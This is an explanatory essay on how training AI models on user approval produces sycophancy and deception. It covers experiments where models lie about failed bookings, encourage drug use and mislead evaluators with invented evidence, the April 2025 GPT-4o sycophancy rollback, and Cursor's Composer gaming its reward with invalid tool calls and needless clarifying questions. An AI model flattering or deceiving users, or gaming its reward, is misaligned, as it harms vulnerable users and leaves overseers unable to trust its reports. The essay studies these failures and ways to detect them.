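Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models. The first checks whether a model changes its quiz answer when the user suggests a different one. The second checks whether the model praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more warmly when the user claims to have written it or to like it. The third measures toxic language in sentences the model completes. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often did no worse than before training. Models trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

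The harmful behavior carried over to sub-environments that the researchers had left out of training, and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained on advice about actions also lied about bookings. The public tests measured other things, such as agreement about trivia, so they missed this behavior.

Adding safety data to the training made detection harder. The researchers mixed in two public datasets of safe and unsafe answers, which supplied up to 75% of the training examples. Harmful behavior in therapy conversations hardly fell, but scores on the public tests improved. A developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

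The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In therapy talk and politics, it removed most of the blatant cases, but the model learned harmful habits from the borderline ones. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter let this through even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors. Travellers would have discovered the original lie at the airport, but users who were talked out of a trip may never find out that they were misled.

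Graders had similar trouble when used as detectors after training. They recognised open encouragement of drug use much more reliably than a subtle nudge. In milder cases such as overspending, they counted encouragement as harmful only if they also had evidence that the user was gullible. Outside auditors have a further disadvantage because finding this kind of failure may require conversations like those used in training, which only the developer has.

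Reading the model's reasoning wasn't conclusive either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, the notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, and only one of 20 sampled answers advised against taking it.

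### Wrong answers that convince real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real people to judge models before and after training, whereas the experiments above used only simulated users. One model, based on Llama-2-7B, answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote programs. The researchers trained the first with reward models fitted to human judgements. They rewarded the second when its programs passed two simple tests, because they had seen that people usually check a program with two or three.

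They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes per question and access to the story, and the students had ten minutes and could run the code. The models' accuracy barely improved after training, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. For the story questions, the chance that evaluators would accept a wrong answer rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models quoted invented evidence more convincingly and wrote faulty programs that passed all the evaluators' own tests.

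Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Carroll also co-led the experiments on gameable users. The three found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, so the model being trained usually had to guess. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

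They repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model, and gave both it and the reward model access to the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the missing text again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose. Part of the original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or on other details of the setup.

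Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting long texts is common in popular training software. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This plausibly describes some annotation work, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction.

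Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so there is still evidence that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. That evidence no longer shows that ordinary training has this effect when the model is able to find correct answers. Their criticism weakens the programming result less. The code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

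Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a network's internal activity to separate good programs from bad. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, it scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues had trained themselves. A detector that catches a failure trained in deliberately may therefore miss one that arose from the reward.

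### People's preference for answers that mislead them

The evidence that people prefer sycophantic advice is stronger, because it comes from their own ratings and doesn't depend on a training setup. In their earlier experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated such advice about 9% higher even though it made them less willing to repair a relationship. In March 2026, they published a fuller version in *Science* with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

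The third experiment tested whether people's beliefs about who wrote the advice change its effect. All 801 participants read replies written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower if they thought it came from an AI. Sycophantic replies shifted their judgement of the conflict by about the same amount whichever source they were told, so labelling the advice as AI-written didn't protect them. Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 15% higher than that of the non-sycophantic ones.

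Participants also favored the sycophantic model on measures other than quality ratings. Those who received sycophantic advice trusted the model's competence and integrity 6 to 9% more, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". If a developer added survey questions about trust and honesty to a satisfaction score, the sycophantic model would probably do better on those too.

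When participants later wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice. Developers rarely see what users write to a partner or friend after closing the chat.

The experiments compared replies that approved of the user's actions with replies that disapproved, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism. The participants were English speakers in the United States, and the researchers measured whether they intended to return, not whether they did.

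People can also fail to notice advice that works against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants would choose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% would otherwise have chosen the inferior option, that increase would raise the share to 56–67%. The same paper cites a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to attempt manipulation did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Counting manipulative answers may therefore give a poor estimate of the harm they do.

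### Whether simulated users resemble a real product

The main objection to the experiments on gameable users is that both the users and the model were unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who try gambling don't reliably enjoy it. The model had 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which makes it far smaller than the leading assistants. Williams, Carroll and colleagues accept that some of their settings are artificial and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They also found similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. This rules out a quirk of one model but is little evidence about the much larger systems of 2026.

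The paper replies that most of the users don't need to be realistic. If a small minority rewards harmful answers in the way the simulation assumes, training can produce a model that harms only that minority. Such people very likely exist, since some users want their opinions confirmed, some give a rating before the consequences arrive, and others can't see that a tool has failed.

The reply answers the doubt about how many users are gameable, but the result also requires a reward based mainly on user approval. In the simulation, the reward consisted of user approval and a small penalty for long responses. Commercial developers usually combine several signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. Because user signals were noisy, the developers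 used predictions of users' thumbs-up reactions only to choose training examples. OpenAI, however, included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the reward for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Meta has also tested user approval as a direct reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They added its score to rewards for helpfulness and safety and used the total to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained without that reward. Its tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for the heart reward, the model began ending conversations with "Bye!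 Sending Love!"

This experiment removes much of the objection about simulated feedback and model size, because real users' approval changed a model nearly nine times as large. However, the habits it produced were far milder than encouraging theft, and its headline results are averages over all users, which would barely change if a model mistreated 2% of them. Targeting was at least possible, because the reward model was given up to ten turns of conversation before each reply and so could have learned that different users like different things.

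Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. At that rate, 10 million messages would yield 10,000 hearts. If 2% of users were gameable and gave hearts as often as everyone else, they would supply 200. That may be too few to teach a model anything, although dependent users might give hearts more often, and a large product can collect many times 10 million messages. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information, which suggests that a few ratings can matter. But those users plant the false information deliberately, and it reaches everyone, so the result doesn't show that sincere ratings from vulnerable people would teach a model to target them.

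Williams, Carroll and colleagues cited two pieces of outside evidence for their results. The first was the study by Wen and colleagues, which is weaker support now that Carroll and others have found the problems in its training code. The second was that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. Those cases come from a handful of news reports, which can't show that the training caused the replies.

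A direct test would mean repeatedly releasing a model to real users, some of them vulnerable, and retraining it on their ratings. The researchers decided against this because it would have been very costly and, in settings such as therapy, possibly unethical.

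## A/B tests on users and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally ran one round of a similar experiment. It trained an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test and liked it. OpenAI then released it on ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

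### How an A/B test of a model works

In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to two groups. Group A keeps the current model and group B gets the new one, usually without knowing it. Random assignment means the groups differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. If the groups then behave more differently than chance would explain, the new model is the probable cause. Developers generally assign users rather than individual conversations, because someone who used both models would carry habits, and perhaps stored memories, from one to the other.

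Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are an easy way to measure the result of an A/B test, but few people give them, and those who do may not be typical. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, notes that people press thumbs-down in frustration and wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. The app can also show a user two answers to the same message and ask which is better. This side-by-side comparison removes a lot of noise because the same person judges both answers, but it records only their preference at that moment. Return visits can be measured for all users, including those who never rate anything.

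Suppose each group has 50,000 users, and 40.0% of group A and 40.8% of group B open the app the next day. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to luck, is

√[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

where p is the share who return and n is the number of users. Here it comes to 0.31 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the new model's effect runs from about 0.2 to 1.4 points. The developer can be fairly sure that the new model brings people back more often. Nothing in the calculation explains why they come back.

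The length of an A/B test limits what it can measure. A team that wants to know whether people return weekly needs more than a week of data. A team that checks the results daily and stops at the first good one will often mistake luck for improvement, so careful teams fix the length in advance. A common rule is to launch the new version if the main measure has risen and nothing else the team tracks has clearly got worse. The launch decision therefore depends heavily on which measures the team tracks.

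### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. The April version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, though it called this an early assessment. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

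Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattery lowers an answer's score by 1 point on the primary signal. The thumbs signal adds 0.6, and memory adds another 0.6 by making the flattery more personal. With either change alone, a flattering answer still scores 0.4 points below a plain one, so training discourages it, but with both it scores 0.2 points above, and training reinforces it. Testing each change separately would miss the problem.

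OpenAI had already used user preferences to train GPT-4o before April, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

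Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give the fullest account of the launch decision in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the April update using slightly different recipes, chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested these on users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

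OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good too. None of the launch checks specifically tracked sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had to weigh that impression against the good results, and decided to launch the update.

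Lambert finds the mistake easy to understand. A review like this produces hundreds of signals, nearly all pointing the same way, and researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. With so many measurements, a team can also come to think that they cover everything.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of its responses. ChatGPT told one person that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. VentureBeat (2025) reports that it called another user's plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000. When a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, it praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

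By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions from before and after the change. According to Fortune (2025), the earlier version included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". A system prompt is easy to change but has less influence than training, so on Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier model, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon, Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, Fortune reported.

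### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI published its explanation within a week. The New York Times published its report seven months later. The two accounts disagree on some points and differ in emphasis on others.

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Testers before launch | Some felt that the model was slightly off; hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for tone found it too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel about sycophancy |
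| Result of the A/B test | Users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred it and returned to it daily more often |
| Cause | Several changes that combined badly | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked |
| Version restored | An earlier model with "more balanced responses" | GG, released in late March and already sycophantic |

The lesson depends on what the testers noticed, which is disputed. If they had only a vague unease, OpenAI's mistake was to ignore a hunch, but if they had identified sycophancy, the company had a specific warning that it could have checked by grading some answers. Both accounts may be partly right, since OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a Slack channel is not a formal objection to a launch. The three employees who described the channel to reporters did so after the outcome was known, which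 can make memories seem more definite, and OpenAI had a reputation to protect when it wrote its account.

The explanations of the cause are easier to reconcile, because the thumbs signal was one of the combined changes. OpenAI's description of the restored model can also be true if "more balanced" means more balanced than HH. But the rollback returned users to GG, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

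The choice mattered because GG then stayed in use. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show that sycophancy caused the crises. HH was public for only a few days, so the reporters are mostly concerned about versions that passed the same kind of review and attracted less ridicule.

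### Why the test passed the model

The sample was probably large enough. Flattery in HH was common, and about 200 independent answers from each model would usually reveal a doubling from, say, 10% to 20%. But OpenAI didn't have a launch check that counted flattery, and flattery could improve the results on the measures it did use.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices record approval, which OpenAI had also trained the model on. A test that uses the same signal mainly confirms that the training worked. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Users always do both when they rate their own conversations.

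Choosing the best of several candidates adds to the effect. Suppose five versions vary in how much users approve of them, with half the variance due to real helpfulness and half to flattery. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the winner averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in approval and 0.82 above the mean in flattery. Selection then makes the released model more sycophantic even if user approval was not part of the training reward.

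In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests and then met a public backlash. Users may likewise prefer a flattering answer in a single comparison but find flattery irritating when every answer contains it.

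Piper's guess would explain why test users liked a model that others denounced within two days, but there are other possible explanations. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and quieter ones may have gone on liking the model. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a public question session that some people had appreciated its outgoing, emoji-rich personality. People in the test also had little opportunity to compare their experiences. After the release, anyone could see on Reddit that ChatGPT praised strangers' joke businesses as warmly as their own ideas, and could test it with an absurd idea themselves. If either of these explanations is right, the model would also have passed a longer A/B test with the same measures.

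Return visits are also a flawed measure because harm to users can increase them. Suppose 1% of users become dependent on a new model and go from opening the app on 40% of days to 95%, while everyone else's usage stays the same. The average daily return rate rises by 0.55 percentage points, about two thirds of the gain in the earlier example. Someone looking only at the average would see an improvement and miss that it came from a small group of users becoming dependent.

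Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because people who were already lonely used it more. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that people who return more often are benefiting more.

An A/B test also measures only the difference from the current model, which for HH was presumably GG. If both models flatter users, users' reactions can show which model they prefer but not whether either is acceptable. The problem grows when a company ships many updates. If each of five updates increased the rate of sycophantic answers by 20%, each change might look tolerable, but the final rate would be about two and a half times the original.

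OpenAI caught HH because its flattery was so obvious. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, wrote that GPT-4o had been "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Stewart expected later systems to be more skilful and harder to detect. GG is already a partial example, since its flattery was obvious enough for Altman to complain about it but not enough to stop OpenAI from restoring it.

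### Better measures and their costs

Web companies try to limit the damage from a misleading main measure by adding guardrails, which are measures that must not worsen by more than a set margin, however well the new version does otherwise. For sycophancy, a grader could score a random sample of answers from both groups against a written definition, regardless of whether users liked them. Suppose 5% of the current model's answers are sycophantic and the developer will accept a rise of at most half a percentage point. If the two models are equally sycophantic, showing that the new one stays within the margin takes about 30,000 independent answers from each. An automated grader can score that many answers cheaply, but paying people to do it would be expensive.

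Meta's experiment with heart emojis showed why such extra measures are useful, since only the separate scores for helpfulness and safety revealed what the model had lost. But someone has to define sycophancy, check the grader for mistakes and let software read a sample of users' conversations.

Comparing the groups' conversations is also difficult because they can differ in kind after the first answer. A warmer model may draw people into more personal subjects, where sycophancy is more common, so its overall rate of sycophancy could rise even if it behaved no worse on any one subject. The developer can compare only first answers, or compare conversations on the same subject, but then misses part of the model's effect on long conversations.

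Running the test for longer is a more familiar remedy, supported by years of experiments on websites. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a test of Microsoft's search engine Bing that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. A team watching only those figures in the short term would have launched the bug. The researchers recommended measuring how often people come back, reasoning that they return to a search engine that works.

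That recommendation is less safe for a chatbot, because people may return to a chatbot that takes their side, whereas they return to a search engine because it found what they wanted. HH did well on daily return, which is close to the measure that the Bing researchers preferred. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice also made people more willing to return. Running a test for longer helps only if the harm would eventually show up in what the test measures.

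Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-Term*, describe a method that could be more useful. To study how adverts on Google changed users' behaviour over time, they showed two groups different adverts for a long period and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking came from what users had learned earlier. People who had seen low-quality adverts became less likely to click on any adverts, so a change that earned more during a test could earn less afterwards. Google used the findings to justify halving the advert load on its mobile search pages.

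A chatbot developer could do the same by giving both groups the same honest model after two months on different ones. If people in the flattered group then rejected more corrections, or asked for reassurance more often, the earlier model had changed them. But developers can release updates less than two months apart. OpenAI released GG in late March and HH about four weeks later. The experiment would also deliberately keep people on a model that might be harming them.

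A developer can detect slow drift across updates with a held-out group, a small random set of users who stay on an old model through several releases and are then compared with everyone else. This can reveal a cumulative change even when each update's effect is too small to notice. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, however, holding out 1% of users would have left 5 million people without improvements, including safety fixes, and OpenAI would have had to keep the old model running. Some of those users would have noticed and left, making the remaining group less typical. The old model could also have been sycophantic already, so the developer still needs an outside standard, such as the comparison with human advice that Cheng and colleagues used.

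The developer can look for harm to a minority of users by analysing the results by subgroup, but checking many groups produces false alarms. With 20 independent subgroups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, there is a 64% chance of at least one alarm when nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% among the 20 groups keeps the overall chance to about 5% but nearly doubles the number of users needed in each group. The groups also have to be defined by what people did before the test, since the new model may change what they do during it.

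The groups that matter most may be the hardest to identify. Finding out whether a model is worse for people prone to delusions means guessing who they are from their conversations, and many users would object to that. Checking the whole distribution of use instead of the average is less intrusive. If more people in group B than in group A, as a share of each group, have tripled their daily time in the app, someone should find out why, even if the average has barely moved.

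To collect delayed ratings, a developer would ask users a week or a month later whether an answer had helped. This suits cases in which users later find out that the answer was wrong, such as when a loan takes eleven years to repay instead of eight or a hotel has no record of a booking. It works less well for personal advice, because a person who never apologised to a friend may go on believing that the assistant was right. Few people answer such surveys, and those who have been badly harmed may be the least likely to. The results also arrive after the developer wants to launch, so they are more useful for improving the next reward than for deciding whether to launch the current model.

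### What OpenAI changed

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users willing to give direct feedback, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and improve its A/B tests. Three days earlier, it had promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback.

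OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) shows that the company kept its promise to measure sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040, where lower is better. The company also graded a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, the kind of independent measure that the April test had lacked. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in the fast model's answers than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paying users.

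The live figures are relative, so they don't show how common sycophancy still is. A fall of 69% leaves about 3% of answers sycophantic if the old rate was 10%, and about 0.3% if it was 1%. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. That is a sensible way to reduce the behaviour, but if the same or a similar grader then scores the finished model, a good result may partly reflect what the model learned about the grader. The card's discussion of sycophancy doesn't describe how similar the training and evaluation graders were or give a score that would have stopped the release.

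In later updates, OpenAI again combined new checks with reliance on users' reactions. It announced that it had made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that the model was too formal, and said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to the notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on the company's forum. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, for an update launched in October 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update focused on tone and conversational flow, and conceded that problems in these areas "don't always show up in benchmarks" (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026).

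OpenAI soon had to update GPT-5.3 Instant as well. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, users complained that ChatGPT was ending answers with teasers such as "you'll never believe", and OpenAI released an update to reduce them. The Particle.news summary of the release notes doesn't give a cause, so the habit may not have come from training on approval. But it was another change in tone that reached the public and annoyed users enough that they reported it.

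It is harder to tell how far OpenAI changed its measures of success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

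Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman sent staff a memo on 1 December calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to Wall Street Journal passages quoted by ziyunli, the memo referred to user signals like those used to train GPT-4o. That suggests OpenAI still considered such signals useful, though it may have combined them with stronger checks than it had in April.

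Lambert argued soon after the incident that critics were wrong to suspect a deliberate attempt to hook users. People who train models' behaviour at several laboratories had told Lambert that they weren't thinking about retention. Both this account and the New York Times report can be true, because trainers can aim for a more helpful personality while others choose between the finished candidate models by how often people return.

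Outside investigators may learn more about how those choices are made. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. Internal launch records could show whether a poor sycophancy score has ever kept OpenAI from launching a model that users preferred.

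## Staged rollouts and models retrained on live use

OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o over about a day. In a slower release, a small share of users would have received the model first, and OpenAI could have withdrawn it before most people saw it, but only if staff had recognised the problem while that share was still small. By contrast, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains a model on its users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours.

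### From a few users to everyone

A staged rollout often starts with the developer's own staff and then moves to randomly chosen users, perhaps 0.1%, then 1%, 10%, 50% and finally everyone. People who receive the new model at one stage keep it at the next, so the first group has used it longest. At every stage before the last, a comparable group stays on the old model, which makes the stage an A/B test. If the first users are volunteers or all live in one country, their results may not hold for other users.

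The developer waits before each increase, for what engineers call a soak period. One day covers the daily cycle of use, and a week also covers the difference between working days and weekends. The period must also be long enough for users to send complaints and for graders to label a sample of answers.

Stopping rules define which results pause the rollout and which reverse it. A team might pause if the share of sycophantic answers rises half a percentage point above the old model's, and return to the old model if it rises two points. It should write these limits down beforehand, because people who have worked on a model for months can find an excuse for almost any bad number. Repeated checks will produce some false alarms, but investigating one takes only a few days, while a missed failure may reach ten times as many people at the next stage.

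Switching back to the old model needs testing too. The old model must still have enough servers to take over all the traffic, and staff should have practised the switch. They should also test the old model on conversations that began with the new one, because the new model's answers stay in those conversations and any memories it saved stay in users' accounts.

For a product with 1.2 billion weekly users, the 1% stage contains 12 million people. A failure that affects one user in 10,000 each week would reach 1,200 of them. If a reliable grader labelled one independent answer from each of 12 million people on each model, a developer could detect a rise from 1 to about 1.12 failures per 10,000 answers. The 0.1% stage has five times the sample needed to detect a doubling. At this scale, adding users helps little, and detection depends mostly on what the developer measures and how long it waits.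 For example, flattering answers can spread without triggering a stopping rule if nobody counts them.

### Failures that take time to appear

An hour at the 1% stage produces many first replies but hardly any conversations that have gone on for days. If a model slowly gives in to a user's mistaken belief over a hundred turns, the early data won't show the problem.

Other failures appear only after weeks of use. Suppose a new model makes one user in 10,000 dependent on it after three weeks. A developer that spends two days at 1% and two days at 10% before releasing the model to everyone will have exposed all 1.2 billion users before the first case appears. If it notices the problem only then, up to 120,000 people may be affected. Holding the 1% stage for four weeks would limit that to 1,200, but everyone else would wait a month for any improvements, and the next update might be ready before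 then.

An easier compromise is to keep monitoring the first group after the rollout expands to other users. In the four-day plan, however, that group starts only four days before everyone else. A soak period also fails to detect the slow drift across model generations that A/B tests miss.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

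0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The real reward was more complicated. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands across a whole project. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor starts each cycle by recording how users respond to the current version. It turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the model's weights and runs the new version through its test suites. If there are no significant regressions, the new version goes live. The cycle takes about five hours.

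The speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning works best when the scored answers come from the model being updated. Once the weights change, the old answers come from a slightly different model, and collecting new ones requires another release. Training on old answers also raises the risk of over-optimisation.

One of the test suites is CursorBench. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says its tasks came from the coding sessions of the company's own engineers. The typical task has a short, vague description and requires changes to 181 lines of code, far more than tasks in public benchmarks. Cursor also tests behaviour, such as whether a model handles ambiguous requests and whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question, so the check before release covers more than whether the code is correct. But tasks from Cursor's own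 staff may not cover the ways less experienced programmers use the product.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. If the changes are relative and, for example, 70% of edits stayed before, about 71.6% stay now. The first two measures are close to the reactions a developer would use as rewards. Latency is better evidence of improvement, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

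A five-hour cycle is too short for a long soak period. At full pace, Cursor could release about 134 versions in four weeks, and a problem that took three weeks to develop in one user could span 100 of them. Drift would also build up quickly. A bad habit that became 0.1% more common with each version would be 14% more common after four weeks.

### Two ways around the reward

Cursor's model, Composer, reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a set format that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

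Discarding examples with broken calls still affected what the model learned. Honest attempts at hard tasks kept earning negative rewards, which made them less likely. The probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to one, so actions that training never penalised, such as broken calls, could become more likely in their place. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

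In the second evasion, which looked more like good behaviour, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and code it didn't write could not count against it. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a fix the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply. Staff caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

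Tab's reward helps explain the problem. Tab earns zero when it shows nothing, which is right because the user hadn't asked for anything. A Composer user has asked for an edit, so the reward should have penalized needless questions, but it didn't.

Asking questions instead of making risky edits can even improve the published measures. Suppose users make 100 requests, 60 easy and 40 risky, and keep 90% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones, or 74 edits in total. If the model asks a question in place of 30 of the risky edits, it makes only 70 edits, and users keep 59 of them, or 84%. The share of edits kept rises by ten points, although users have fewer working edits unless they answer the questions and try again. A polite question is also unlikely to provoke a dissatisfied reply.

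### Whether users expose reward hacking

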